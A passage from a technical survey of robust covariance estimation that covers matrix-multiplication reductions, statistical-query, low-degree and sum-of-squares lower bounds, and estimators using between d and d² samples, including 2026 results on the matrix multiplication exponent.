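Both obstacles disappear if the algorithm can output a weight for each sample instead of a matrix. The weights must make the weighted covariance close to Σ. On clean data equal weights suffice, so no computation is needed. All the efficient robust estimators known in 2019 produced such weights or could be written that way.

Cheng and colleagues constructed a corrupted dataset on which even this seems to require a matrix product. The clean samples come from N(0, I). The construction also fixes a subspace of dimension d/2, given by a d × d/2 matrix U with perpendicular columns of length 1. The outliers come from a Gaussian with slightly more variance inside the subspace and slightly less outside it:

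Σ′ = (I + 2δUUᵀ) / (1 + δ), where δ = c/(ε√d)

and c is of order √log d. The trace of Σ′ is d, so outliers and clean samples have the same expected squared length.

For d = 10,000, ε = 0.1 and c = 3, δ is 0.3. Outliers then have variance 1.23 in every direction inside the subspace and 0.77 in every direction orthogonal to it. A clean sample has squared length 10,000 ± 141 and an outlier 10,000 ± 145, so length does not distinguish them. After projection onto the subspace, a clean sample has squared length 5,000 ± 100 and an outlier about 6,150, more than ten standard deviations higher. Together, the outliers cause a Frobenius error of 2.3 in the sample covariance.

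Good weights would reveal most of these outliers. If the weighted covariance is within a constant of I in Frobenius norm, the weighted average of the squared length inside the subspace can exceed d/2 by at most order √d. Each outlier's squared length there exceeds d/2 by order c√d/ε, so the outliers can have total weight at most ε/4, compared with ε under equal weights. At least half of them then have weight at most 1/(2N). Since no weight may exceed 1/((1 − ε)N) and the weights must sum to 1, at most 2εN samples can have weight this low. Finding these samples takes only N steps.

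An algorithm that finds good weights therefore also solves what the paper describes as identifying columns with larger norms in a product matrix. That matrix is UᵀX, where X is the data matrix, and the squared norm of each column is the squared length of a data point's projection onto the subspace. Computing UᵀX directly takes as many steps as computing the sample covariance, up to constants, even when U is known. The weight-finding algorithm is not given U, so it would have to do at least as well with less information.

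The squared length of a sample's projection onto the subspace, XᵢᵀUUᵀXᵢ, is a quadratic polynomial in the sample. Evaluating one such polynomial at every sample is also the basic operation of the implicit products in the 2019 algorithm. A faster way to approximate these values would defeat the argument and might also speed up the algorithm.

The reduction is rigorous, but it starts from a conjecture by Cheng and colleagues that the column-norm problem is hard. They formulated the problem for this purpose, so it lacks the long history of failed attempts that matrix multiplication has. They estimate that compressing UᵀX needs order d² rows, which cannot be right, since UᵀX itself has only d/2. The relative gap between the two kinds of sample is of order √(log d/d), and order d/log d rows are enough to detect it. Compression therefore saves a logarithmic factor but does not change the exponent.

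The saving is larger at moderate sizes. In the example above, measuring each sample along 100 of the 5,000 columns of U is enough. Clean samples then have squared length 100 ± 14 and outliers 123 ± 17. Flagging every sample above 120 selects about 13 per cent of the data, within the 20 per cent the problem allows, and includes 55 per cent of the outliers. This takes a fiftieth of the work of computing UᵀX by the schoolbook method. For fixed ε, the number of directions needed grows nearly in proportion to d, so this does not contradict the conjecture about exponents. But the conjecture gives little reason to think that finding weights must be slow at d = 10,000.

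### The exponents in 2026

Until the summer of 2026, progress on square matrix multiplication changed only the fourth decimal place of the bound on its exponent, ω. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues, 2026) lowered the bound from 2.371339 to 2.371177, partly with AlphaEvolve, an AI system that improves programs. In October, an AI-generated proof from OpenAI lowered it to 9/4.

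That proof builds matrix products out of polynomial products, which need few multiplications. Multiplying two polynomials with *a* coefficients each term by term takes *a*² multiplications, but evaluating both at 2*a* − 1 points, multiplying the values and interpolating takes only 2*a* − 1. *Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) and *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) give versions of the proof that work over every field, while the original covered the complex numbers.

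The exponent of 3.125 for the d × d² shape comes from setting k = 2 in Uznański's bound of 1 + k + 1/(4k), which holds for multiplying a d × d^k matrix by a d^k × d matrix when k is at least 1/2. Amanov and colleagues showed that no combination of the proof's ingredients can give a lower exponent. The table leaves out constants, logarithms, κ and ε, and assumes N = d² and one fast multiplication per round of the filter.

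| Computation | Exponents used in 2019 | Exponents of 2026 | Steps for d = 1,000 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the data | d³ | d³ | 10^9 |
| Sample covariance, and the robust algorithms of 2019 and 2020 | d^3.26 | d^3.125 | 10^9.4 |
| Recursive halving of 2016 | d^4.74 | d^4.5 | 10^13.5 |
| Covariance filter of 2016, worst case | d^5.26 | d^5.125 | 10^15.4 |

Including its dependence on ε and κ, the 2020 algorithm takes Õ(d^3.125 log κ)/ε² steps. Any method has to read the data, so a robust algorithm that beat matrix multiplication could now gain at most a factor of d^0.125. This factor is 2.4 for d = 1,000 and 3.2 for d = 10,000, far less than the logarithmic factors in the existing robust algorithms.

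On 24 November 2026 OpenAI proved a matching lower bound, so ω is exactly 9/4. *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the formal proof and confirmed it with two independent proof checkers. On its own, the result for square matrices gives no new bound for the d × d² shape. Nesting such a product with its two rearranged versions gives a square product of size d⁴, so three times the rectangular exponent is at least 4 × 9/4 = 9. The exponent is therefore at least 3, which already follows from the size of the data.

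*Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the formal proof also covers exact statements for rectangular shapes. Even a proof that 3.125 is optimal would leave the covariance question open, because these lower bounds apply to arithmetic circuits that compute the product exactly for every input. A covariance estimator may use randomness, make small errors and fail on data that a Gaussian would almost never produce.

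### Multiplication on real machines

Nobody computes a sample covariance with the algorithms behind the record exponents. Quanta Magazine (2022) reported that the record algorithms of that time beat simpler ones, such as Strassen's from 1969, only for absurdly large matrices. The 2026 results have not changed this. OpenAI's argument for the upper bound is non-constructive and gives "no competitive finite matrix size", according to *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of OpenAI's release. *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026) gives an explicit algorithm in integer arithmetic, but its contribution is also to the exponent.

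Methods that split matrices into small blocks are closer to practical use. *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions for Matrix Multiplication* (Kauers, Moosbauer and Wood, 2026) reduces the exponent of a method based on 6 × 6 blocks from 2.8075 to 2.8016 while keeping the constant factor reasonable. For d = 1,000 and a million samples, cutting the data into a thousand square blocks and multiplying each this way would be about four times as fast as the schoolbook method if the constant factor were 1. Additions and data movement cancel much of such a gain, and Weinstein judges in *Will fast matrix multiplication ever be practical?* (2026) that fast methods still struggle to beat conventional ones in everyday computation.

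With schoolbook multiplication, computing the sample covariance of d² samples takes d times as long as reading the data, instead of d^0.125 times. The sketching bound still applies, because it limits the number of compressed points regardless of the multiplication method. But an estimator that found good weights from a hundred measurements per sample would take a tenth as many steps as the sample covariance at d = 1,000 and a hundredth as many at d = 10,000. The 2019 evidence does not rule out such an estimator at those sizes.

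## Evidence since 2017 that fast algorithms need about d² samples

For a constant ε, the fast algorithms described so far use at least d² samples. Achieving a small relative Frobenius error requires that many even when the data are clean. For constant relative spectral error, the matrix-depth estimator of Chen and colleagues needs only a constant multiple of d samples, but it takes exponential time. In 10,000 dimensions, ignoring constants, this estimator needs 10⁴ samples, while the filter and its successors use 10⁸.

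In *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (2017; preprint 2016), Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart asked whether the gap is inherent. They proved that no polynomial-time algorithm in one large class, the statistical query algorithms, can reach constant spectral error from d^(2−c) samples, for any constant c > 0.

### Algorithms that ask only for averages

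The class consists of statistical query (SQ) algorithms, which learn about the distribution only by submitting bounded functions of a single sample to an oracle. The oracle returns each function's average over the distribution, to within a stated tolerance, and the algorithm can use earlier answers to choose later functions. The filter fits this description because the variance along a direction, the fraction of points beyond a threshold and the average of (yᵀMy)² are all averages of this kind.

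An average over N samples has an error of about 1/√N, so answering one query to tolerance γ takes about 1/γ² samples. A lower bound in this model therefore combines a tolerance, which translates into a number of samples, with a number of queries, which translates into running time. The number of queries is essential because, with unlimited time, an SQ algorithm can estimate Σ from about d samples by querying every direction in a fine net.

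The model excludes algorithms that examine several samples together, such as Gaussian elimination and Hardt and Moitra's search for linearly dependent points.

### A hidden direction with three matching moments

The hard datasets differ from N(0, I) only along a random unit vector v. Along v the data follow a one-dimensional distribution A, and in directions perpendicular to v they are independent standard Gaussians. A is a mixture of clean samples and outliers, and the adversary designs the outliers so that A has the same mean, variance and third moment as N(0, 1).

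For example, let ε = 0.1 and let the clean samples have variance 0.5 along v. The adversary draws its outliers from two Gaussians with variance 1.5, centred at 2 and −2. An outlier's average squared coordinate along v is then 4 + 1.5 = 5.5, and the total variance is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 1

The mean and third moment are zero by symmetry, and the covariance of the corrupted data is exactly I, so an algorithm that looks only at variances cannot detect the corruption. But the true variance along v is 0.5, so the estimate I is too large by a factor of two in that direction.

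The fourth moment does differ. For N(0, 1) it is 3, and here it is

0.9 × 3 × 0.5² + 0.1 × (2⁴ + 6 × 2² × 1.5 + 3 × 1.5²) = 6.55

Anyone who knew v could detect the corruption with a thousand samples, even without the fourth moment, because about 61 per cent of the points lie within 0.67 of zero along v, compared with 50 per cent for a standard Gaussian. But a random direction u in 10,000 dimensions has an inner product of only about 0.01 with v, so the fourth moment along u exceeds the Gaussian value of 3 by 3.55 × 0.01⁴, or about 4 × 10⁻⁸.

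The covariance filter finds v from the covariance matrix of the lifted samples. The variance of (vᵀX)² is 6.55 − 1 = 5.55 instead of 2, so this matrix has one eigenvalue that is too large, but sampling noise can hide it. The lifted space has about 5 × 10⁷ dimensions, and by the formula for the top eigenvalue of clean data, noise alone raises that eigenvalue from 2 to about 3 when N = 10⁹, but to about 10,000 when N = 10⁴. The filter can therefore detect the outliers with a large enough constant times d² samples, but not with d samples.

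### Why queries cannot find the direction

In high dimensions, exponentially many unit vectors can all be nearly perpendicular to one another. Suppose v is one of them. The oracle may answer a query with the average under N(0, I) whenever that is within the tolerance of the true average. This answer rules out only the candidates whose average would differ from it by more than the tolerance, so the number of queries needed depends on how many candidates each query can rule out.

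The number of samples needed depends on how strongly the distributions for two candidates v and v′ are correlated. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart write this correlation as a series in powers of v · v′. Each moment of A that matches the Gaussian removes a term, so with three matching moments the series begins at (v · v′)⁴. In the example with d = 10,000, v · v′ is about 0.01 and the leading term is about 5 × 10⁻⁹. Roughly, a query can rule out many candidates only if its tolerance is below the square root of this term, about 7 × 10⁻⁵, which takes about 2 × 10⁸ samples, or 2d². If the variance along v did not match, the series would begin at (v · v′)², and order d samples would be enough.

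The theorem applies to any SQ algorithm that estimates Σ to within a factor of two in every direction. For a constant c below 1/6, the algorithm must either make at least 2^Ω(d^(c/3)) queries, which is more than any polynomial in d, or use a tolerance so fine that a single query takes about d^(2−5c) samples, which is d^1.9 when c = 0.02. In the proof, the clean variance along v is close to 1/5, and the outliers come from two Gaussians of variance 1 centred at ±√(4/(5ε)). The adversary deletes no clean samples, so the bound also holds in Huber's weaker model.

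The paper states the theorem for ε at most c/ln d, but its calculation needs ε to be at least of order 1/log d, and *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* cites it in that form. The calculation needs this because the proof loses a factor of about ε² exp(4/(5ε)) in the number of samples. This loss is harmless when ε is constant and d tends to infinity, but for ε = 0.01 the factor is about 5 × 10³⁰, so the bound is trivial unless d exceeds 10¹⁵.

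### How the requirement depends on ε

Low-degree lower bounds also cover tests that multiply coordinates of different samples, which a query cannot do. A low-degree test computes a polynomial in all Nd numbers of the dataset. Its power is the difference between its average on hidden-direction data and its average on N(0, I) data, divided by its standard deviation on the N(0, I) data. The largest value of this ratio over all polynomials of degree D is the degree-D advantage. If the advantage stays bounded for D somewhat larger than log d, the low-degree method predicts that no polynomial-time test exists. The threshold involves log d because spectral algorithms take about log d rounds of multiplication to find a top eigenvector, and each round raises the degree by a constant.

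Diakonikolas, Hopkins and colleagues (2024), in *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications*, used a low-degree bound from 2021 to show that fast algorithms for constant spectral error should need about

ε²d² + d

samples, up to logarithmic factors, and extended the bound to smaller target errors. The second term is what clean data require.

The factor ε² follows from the construction, because a smaller group of outliers has to lie farther out to make up the missing variance, which makes it easier to detect. With a clean variance of 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the outliers need an average squared distance of 50.5 along v, so the fourth moment is at least 26. In general, the excess fourth moment grows like 1/ε and the leading term of the correlation like 1/ε², so the number of samples needed shrinks like ε².

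The gap between fast and slow algorithms should therefore close once ε falls to about 1/√d. In a million dimensions with ε = 0.01, the bound is 10⁸ samples, compared with 10⁶ for unlimited computation. In 10,000 dimensions with the same ε, the two terms are equal, at 10⁴. These figures leave out constant factors, which raise the number of samples needed. Repeating the rough calculation above for the 10,000-dimensional case, with a clean variance of 0.5, gives about 4 × 10⁶ samples instead of 10⁴. The known polynomial-time algorithms needed about εd² samples until 2024, when new ones came close to the bound.

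The same barrier appears in linear regression when the covariance of the explanatory variables is unknown. Algorithms that tolerate any condition number κ first estimate that covariance to within a constant factor and rescale the data. *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* gives a low-degree bound for algorithms that skip this step. If εκ is above some constant, predicting substantially better than a model with all coefficients zero should take about min(dε²κ², ε²d²) samples. For d = 10⁶, ε = 0.01 and κ = 500, that is 2.5 × 10⁷ samples.

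### Sum-of-squares algorithms

SQ and low-degree bounds do not in general cover algorithms that solve semidefinite programs (SDPs), such as the sum-of-squares method, which has produced many of the best robust estimators. This method certifies polynomial inequalities by solving SDPs that grow with a degree D. It takes roughly d^O(D) steps, so its running time is more than polynomial when D grows with d.

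*Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2024) covers this class too. Non-Gaussian component analysis is the problem of finding a hidden direction v along which data follow a non-Gaussian distribution A. The paper's semidefinite program treats the coordinates of v as unknowns and requires the samples, projected on v, to have roughly the same low-order moments as A. The theorem applies when the first k − 1 moments of A match those of N(0, 1) and its other moments satisfy mild bounds. Given fewer than d^((1−δ)k/2) samples from N(0, I), for a fixed δ > 0, the method cannot rule out such a direction at any degree up to about √(log d), so it cannot tell clean Gaussian data from data with a hidden direction.

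For covariance estimation k is 4, so the threshold is d^(2(1−δ)). The corollary for constant spectral error uses a corrupted fraction of order 1/log d, which again puts the outliers at a distance of about √(log d) along v. The proof uses pseudo-calibration, which makes the result at least as strong as the corresponding low-degree and SQ bounds. The threshold is sharp, since an ordinary spectral algorithm on the k-th moments succeeds with order d^(k/2) samples.

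### The factor log(1/ε) in the error

The adversary stops at three moments because, in Huber's model, it cannot also match the fourth and still cause a constant error. Suppose the clean variance along v is 1 − δ. To restore the total variance to 1, the outliers need an average squared distance of about δ/ε, which adds at least about δ²/ε to the fourth moment. The narrower clean samples lower the fourth moment by only about 6δ. After accounting for the outliers' own share of the variance, the two effects can cancel only if δ is at most about 4ε. A constant error therefore changes the fourth moment, and d² samples are enough to detect the change.

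An adversary who can also delete samples can hide a larger change in variance. Deleting the most extreme ε-fraction of samples along v lowers the fourth moment by order ε log²(1/ε), and outliers that raise it back by the same amount can hide a change in variance of order ε log(1/ε). The filter and every later fast algorithm have error of this order, although estimators with unlimited time reach order ε.

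Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart proved that an adversary who both adds and deletes samples can also make the higher moments match those of N(0, 1), even though the true variance is different. Their construction starts with a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 − δ and subtracts a polynomial of degree M from its density, inside a window whose half-width is a small multiple of √log(1/δ). They choose the polynomial so that the first M moments become those of N(0, 1). The adversary deletes samples where the polynomial is positive and adds them where it is negative. The amount added and deleted stays within order ε as long as δ is at most about ε log(1/ε)/M⁴.

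An SQ algorithm with spectral error of order ε log(1/ε)^(1−c), for a constant c between 0 and 1, must therefore make exponentially many queries or use queries that take about d^(M/3) samples each, where M is of order log(1/ε)^(c/4). No fixed power of d and 1/ε is enough as ε shrinks. But M grows extremely slowly, and with constants set to 1 it stays below 2 even at ε = 10⁻⁶. The theorem is good evidence that no single polynomial-time SQ algorithm reaches error of order ε for every ε, but it leaves open what is possible at ε = 0.01, where the disputed factor log(1/ε) is 4.6.

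For means, the filter's error of ε√log(1/ε) is also the best possible for polynomial-time SQ algorithms. The paper gives a slower algorithm for means that compares tensors of higher moments and reaches error of order ε in d^O(√log(1/ε)) steps. Removing the logarithm therefore takes more than polynomial time, but much less than time exponential in 1/ε. The paper gives no such algorithm for covariances.

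The construction fails in Huber's model because the adversary cannot delete samples. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) gives algorithms with error of order ε in that model. When only the mean is unknown, the algorithm runs in polynomial time and comes within a factor of √2 of the best possible error. When the covariance is also unknown, the running time is polynomial in d but quasi-polynomial in 1/ε (2 raised to a polynomial in log(1/ε)).

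*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023) reduced the running time of robust mean estimation from a large polynomial to almost linear when the covariance is close to I. For covariance estimation, *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination* (2024) still names the 2017 algorithm as the fastest, and no later paper appears to have improved on it. No one has given evidence that covariance estimation must be this slow, so a polynomial-time algorithm may well exist.

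### From classes of algorithms to all algorithms

The SQ and sum-of-squares results apply only to algorithms in those classes. Extending them to the claim that every fast algorithm needs about d² samples is an inference, and similar inferences fail for some problems. If the distribution along v takes only discrete values, lattice basis reduction, a technique from number theory, finds v from order d samples however many moments match. The method fails when the values carry a little noise. It also doesn't work for covariance estimation, because the clean samples are Gaussian along v and lack the exact arithmetic pattern it needs.

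In a 2018 thesis, Samuel Hopkins conjectured precise conditions under which the failure of low-degree tests implies that every polynomial-time test fails. The conjecture concerns distinguishing a structured random graph, or a similar array, from one with independent entries. It requires that relabelling the vertices leave the structured distribution unchanged and that the data carry a constant rate of random noise. Under these conditions, if tests of degree up to slightly above log n have bounded advantage, where n is the number of vertices, then no polynomial-time test should succeed. A stronger version relates higher degrees to longer running times.

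The quasi-polynomial and polynomial-time versions of the low-degree conjecture are both false. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, hid the noisy values of a polynomial over a finite field in a graph. Tests of degree almost n have no advantage, yet an algorithm from coding theory recognises the graph in n^O(log n) steps. Mao (2026), in *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, found a graph distribution on which tests of degree up to any chosen power of log n have zero advantage, but which another test detects in order n² steps. That test multiplies entries of a small part of the adjacency matrix and computes the rank of the result. The example extends to Gaussians in place of random bits. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) gives another noisy problem that is easy despite a low-degree prediction of exponential hardness,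 though the problem lacks the symmetry that the conjecture requires.

These examples depend on error-correcting codes that nobody would expect in a statistical dataset. *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* (Jia and Vijayaraghavan, March 2026) studies a problem closer to covariance estimation. The reference data are Gaussian vectors, each multiplied by its own random scale. In the simplest alternative, a fraction d^(−c) of the samples lies at the origin. With d^c log d samples, about log d of them are there, and checking the samples' lengths reveals them, even after small perturbations. But the advantage of low-degree polynomials stays bounded up to a degree of about d^c/log d. Polynomials respond strongly to samples far from the centre and hardly at all to a small cluster near it. Jia and Vijayaraghavan conjecture that SQ algorithms fail on a related version, in which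 the special samples lie on a line. If so, SQ and low-degree bounds can both be wrong about the same problem.

Neither result gives a faster way to estimate a covariance. The hidden direction in the covariance problem involves no code, and its samples form no cluster. Along v the clean samples are Gaussian with variance 0.5, so no small set of them is close to linearly dependent. Jia and Vijayaraghavan note that a low-dimensional subspace holding a noticeable share of the samples is easy to find, while finding a single hidden direction is believed to be hard. Recovering a subspace with only one dimension missing also remains hard for SQ algorithms and low-degree tests.

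The refutations weaken the argument that a bounded advantage implies hardness. A dataset of N samples in d dimensions is a rectangular array whose rows and columns can be permuted separately, and Buhai and colleagues already had a counterexample of that shape with a polynomial-time test. A vanishing advantage has also been proved to rule out only a limited class of tests. Hsieh, Kane and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Implications of the Low-Degree Heuristic*, showed that for symmetric Gaussian matrices it rules out tests that count copies of one fixed small pattern, but their theorem does not yet cover the top eigenvalue.

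The evidence for the ε²d² bound for covariances is therefore mostly the method's track record. According to Hsieh and colleagues, its predictions match the best known algorithms on a long list of statistical problems, including finding a hidden non-Gaussian direction. Researchers have studied that problem since 2006, and every known fast algorithm for it, apart from the fragile lattice methods, needs about d^(k/2) samples. A reduction from a standard cryptographic assumption would be stronger evidence. Such reductions exist for learning certain mixtures of Gaussians, but none is known for robust covariance estimation.

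## Estimators of 2018 to 2026 that use between d and d² samples

If the lower bounds in the previous section are right, a fast algorithm needs about ε²d² + d samples to reach a constant relative spectral error. For small ε this is far fewer than the d² samples that the filters use, but no known algorithm came close to it for general ε until the end of 2024. The filters need d² samples because they look for outliers in the covariance of the lifted samples, and with fewer samples noise dominates that matrix. The estimators that use fewer samples rely on a property of the clean data that holds once N is a large enough multiple of d.

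### What the estimator has to certify

Suppose Σ = I and an adversary deletes a set S of εN clean samples. The variance along a direction v falls by the share of S along v, which is the sum of (vᵀXᵢ)² over S, divided by N. For Gaussian data and ε = 0.01, the worst set for a given v has a share of about 8 per cent. With enough samples, nearly the same bound holds for all such sets and all directions at once.

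This property also limits the effect of outliers, through the same search for a replacement dataset used for log-concave data. The replacement must agree with the observed data on all but εN points, and the test is now that no 2εN of its points contribute more than a fraction α of its variance in any direction. The clean sample passes, and any other dataset that passes differs from it in at most 2εN points, so their variances in every direction differ by at most a factor of 1/(1 − α). For ε = 0.01, the most extreme two per cent of Gaussian samples contribute 14 per cent of the variance, so the estimated variance in every direction is accurate to within about 17 per cent, apart from sampling noise. The condition number κ does not matter, because the test compares each dataset only with its own covariance.

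In their 2024 paper, Diakonikolas and colleagues express the property through the d × N data matrix M, whose columns are the samples. The largest share over all sets and directions is the maximum of ‖Mu‖²/N over unit vectors u with at most εN nonzero entries. The maximum of ‖Mu‖ over these vectors is called the sparse singular value, because without the limit on nonzero entries it would be the largest singular value of M. Approximating the sparse singular value within any constant factor is hard for worst-case matrices, under the small set expansion hypothesis. But an estimator needs only a certificate, an upper bound that is valid for every matrix and small for nearly all random ones.

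### Proofs made of squares

The sum-of-squares method replaces the search over sets and directions with a search for an algebraic proof. Let wᵢ be 1 if sample i belongs to S and 0 otherwise. The equations wᵢ² = wᵢ and w₁ + … + w_N = εN describe all sets of the right size. We want to prove that

α‖v‖² − (1/N) Σᵢ wᵢ(vᵀXᵢ)²

is never negative when the equations hold. A sum-of-squares proof writes this polynomial as a sum of squares of other polynomials, plus multiples of expressions that the equations make zero. For example, the following identity proves that w is at most 1:

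1 − w = (1 − w)² + (w − w²)

The square cannot be negative, and the last bracket is zero because w² = w.

An SDP can find such proofs. Let m be the vector of all monomials up to degree D/2 in the unknowns. A polynomial of degree D is a sum of squares exactly when it equals mᵀQm for some matrix Q with no negative eigenvalues, and the search for Q is an SDP. With n unknowns, Q has about n^(D/2) rows, so solving the SDP takes n^O(D) steps. A larger D allows more proofs but increases the running time.

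The estimator uses the same method to search for the replacement dataset. Its unknowns are the coordinates of that dataset, a mark on each point that it changes, and the coefficients of a sum-of-squares proof that the dataset passes the test. The SDP returns a pseudo-expectation rather than a dataset. The pseudo-expectation assigns a number to every low-degree polynomial in the unknowns, as if averaging over valid datasets. It is linear, assigns 1 to the constant 1, and never assigns a negative number to a square, but no real distribution may have these averages. The estimate is the pseudo-expectation of the replacement dataset's covariance. It is accurate because there is also a sum-of-squares proof that any two passing datasets have similar variances, and a pseudo-expectation satisfies every inequality that has a sum-of-squares proof of low enough degree.

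### The baseline of εd² samples

Pravesh Kothari, Jacob Steinhardt and David Steurer developed this recipe for robust estimation in work published in 2018, with fourth moments as the certificate. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the share of any εN samples along v is at most

√ε × √(average of (vᵀXᵢ)⁴ over all N samples).

The set S has disappeared from the right-hand side, so only the direction remains to be searched. The fourth moment along v is a quadratic form in v ⊗ v, and the eigenvalues of the average of ZZᵀ over the lifted samples Z bound it in all directions at once. (The direction I/√d has a very large eigenvalue but contributes only a constant, so the certificate treats it separately.) For Gaussian data, the bound on the fourth moment is of order 1 + d²/N. The certified share is therefore of order

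√(ε(1 + d²/N)),

which is small once N is well above εd². The filter needs the noise in the lifted covariance to be smaller than the outliers' effect. Here the noise may be nearly as large as 1/ε, because the factor ε multiplies it. For a target error α, the certificate takes about εd²/α² samples, and α cannot be below order √ε.

*Outlier-robust moment-estimation via sum-of-squares* (Kothari and Steurer, 2017) contains an early version of the covariance guarantee. It holds for any clean dataset whose k-th moments have a sum-of-squares certificate, as long as kε^(1 − 2/k) is below some constant. The condition applies to the dataset itself, so probability is needed only to determine how many random samples are enough to satisfy it.

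The running time is polynomial, but no computer could run the program at the sizes where it would save samples. With d = 10,000 and N = 10⁶, the replacement dataset has 10¹⁰ unknown coordinates, and even the smallest SDP that contains them has a matrix with 10²⁰ entries. *SoS Degree Reduction with Applications to Clustering and Robust Moment Estimation* (2021) describes how researchers have avoided this obstacle for other problems. They analyse a sum-of-squares algorithm, identify the high-degree information it uses, and design an eigenvalue computation that uses the same information without solving an SDP.

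### A certificate from inner products

When ε is very small, a much simpler certificate is enough. For a set S of εN samples, consider the εN × εN matrix of their inner products divided by N. Its largest eigenvalue equals the largest share of S in any direction. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix is at most the largest sum of absolute values in a row. Clean samples have squared length about d and inner products of about √d with one another, so each row sum is at most about

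d/N + ε√d,

up to logarithms. This is small when N is well above d and ε is well below 1/√d, which is 0.01 for d = 10,000.

Before 2024, the known sample requirement jumped at ε = 1/√d, from about d just below that value to εd² = d^1.5 just above it. The lower bound of ε²d² + d has no jump there.

### Higher powers of the same matrix

The row sums give a loose bound because they ignore the signs of the inner products, which mostly cancel. Diakonikolas and colleagues keep the signs by taking a power of the matrix of inner products. Let G be this matrix for a set S, divided by N. For an even number p, the trace of G^p is the sum of the p-th powers of G's eigenvalues, so its p-th root is at least the largest eigenvalue. The root exceeds that eigenvalue by a factor of at most d^(1/p), since G has at most d nonzero eigenvalues. For d = 10,000, this limit is 10 when p = 4 and 1.6 when p = 20.

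The trace of G^p is also a sum over closed walks. Each walk visits p samples of S and returns to the start, and it contributes the product of the inner products between consecutive samples. The trace is a polynomial of degree p in the marks wᵢ, and the certificate has to bound it for every set at once.

The natural bound is the top eigenvalue of a matrix with one row for each way of choosing p/2 samples. Each entry has size about d^(p/2)/N^p. If the entries were independent, the eigenvalue would be about d^(p/2)/N^(3p/4), and a set of εN samples would multiply it by (εN)^(p/2). The p-th root of the product is

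(ε²d²/N)^(1/4),

which is small exactly when N is well above ε²d². But the entries are not independent, and the true eigenvalue is much larger.

The case p = 2 shows why. For d = 10,000, the squared inner product of two clean samples is 10,000 on average and fluctuates by about 14,000. For N = 10⁶ samples, the N × N matrix of these fluctuations has an eigenvalue of about 1.4 × 10⁸, whereas independent entries of the same size would give a top eigenvalue of about 3 × 10⁷. The eigenvalue is larger because a sample that is longer than average tends to have larger squared inner products with all the others, which raises its whole row.

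The remedy is to subtract the bias before computing the eigenvalue. The bias contributes the sum of wᵢwⱼ(‖Xᵢ‖² − d) over all pairs. Since the marks wⱼ add up to εN, this sum is almost exactly εN times the sum of wᵢ(‖Xᵢ‖² − d), which is easy to bound because each term involves only one sample. The remaining matrix has about the same eigenvalue as a matrix with independent entries.

For larger p, the proof groups the walks by which of their samples coincide. It then splits each group into parts that depend on fewer and fewer samples, a standard device known as the Efron–Stein decomposition. The parts with fewer samples are smaller versions of the same problem, so induction deals with them. The part that depends on all the samples behaves nearly like a matrix with independent entries, and bounding its eigenvalues is by far the hardest step. The certified share is at most about

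√ε + √(d/N) + (ε²d²/N)^(1/4),

where the last two terms also carry logarithms and a small power of d.

### What the trade-off parameter buys

The resulting estimator has a parameter γ = 5/p. For ε below a small constant, it draws about

ε²d^(2+2γ) + d^(1+γ)

samples, up to logarithms, runs in time N^O(1/γ), and estimates the variance in every direction to within 10 per cent. A smaller γ brings the number of samples closer to the lower bound and increases the running time. At γ = 1/log d the extra powers of d shrink to constants, and the time is quasi-polynomial, N^O(log d).

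The extra powers are large at ordinary sizes. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, choosing γ = 0.5 gives 10⁸ samples, which equals d². The 2018 baseline needs 10⁶, which is fewer unless γ is below 0.25. With γ = 0.1, the estimator needs about 90,000 samples, but p is then 50, and a running time of N^50 would be about 10²⁵⁰ steps. Since 1/log d is 0.11 for this d, the distinction between polynomial and quasi-polynomial time has no practical meaning.

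The target error matters just as much. For a general error α, the leading term is ε²d^(2+2γ)/α⁴. At α = √ε this is at least d², and so is the baseline's εd²/α², so neither method saves anything at the smallest error it can certify. For ε = 0.01 and α = 0.5, leaving out γ and all constants, the two requirements are 160,000 and 4 million. (The detailed theorem also lists a term of d/(εα), which its proof does not use.)

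The guarantee extends to every subgaussian distribution, meaning one whose tails in each direction are no heavier than those of a Gaussian of comparable variance. For these distributions, a low-degree bound in the same paper suggests that getting the error below a small multiple of √ε takes many more samples, at least about εd³, or 10¹⁰ for d = 10,000 and ε = 0.01. For Gaussian data, the corresponding bound for error α is ε²d²/α⁴ samples. It holds for α down to order ε, where it equals the d²/ε² samples that the covariance filter uses.

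### A fast estimator for very few outliers

At about the same time, Duchi and colleagues independently used the inner products to design an algorithm that looks practical. It needs about d samples, up to logarithmic factors, when ε is below about 1/√d.

1. Split the samples into two halves, and measure the length of each sample relative to the covariance of the other half. Remove samples whose squared length is more than a constant times d, until none remain.
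2. Within each half, find pairs of samples whose inner product, again relative to the other half's covariance, is larger than a threshold of order √d log N. Collect the samples from all such pairs in a set S.
3. Compute how much S contributes to the covariance of all the remaining samples, in the direction v where its share is largest. If that share is small, output the covariance of the remaining samples and stop.
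4. Otherwise, score each sample in S by its squared projection on v. Remove it with probability equal to its score divided by the highest score, and return to step 1.

The last step applies the random filter from 2017 to only the suspicious set. The new part is how the algorithm finds that set. If the outliers, which number at most εN, account for a constant share of the variance along some direction, then after rescaling they must typically lie at a distance of about 1/√ε along it. That direction alone contributes about 1/ε to the inner product of two outliers on the same side, whereas two clean samples have an inner product of about √d. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.001, these values are 1,000 and 100.

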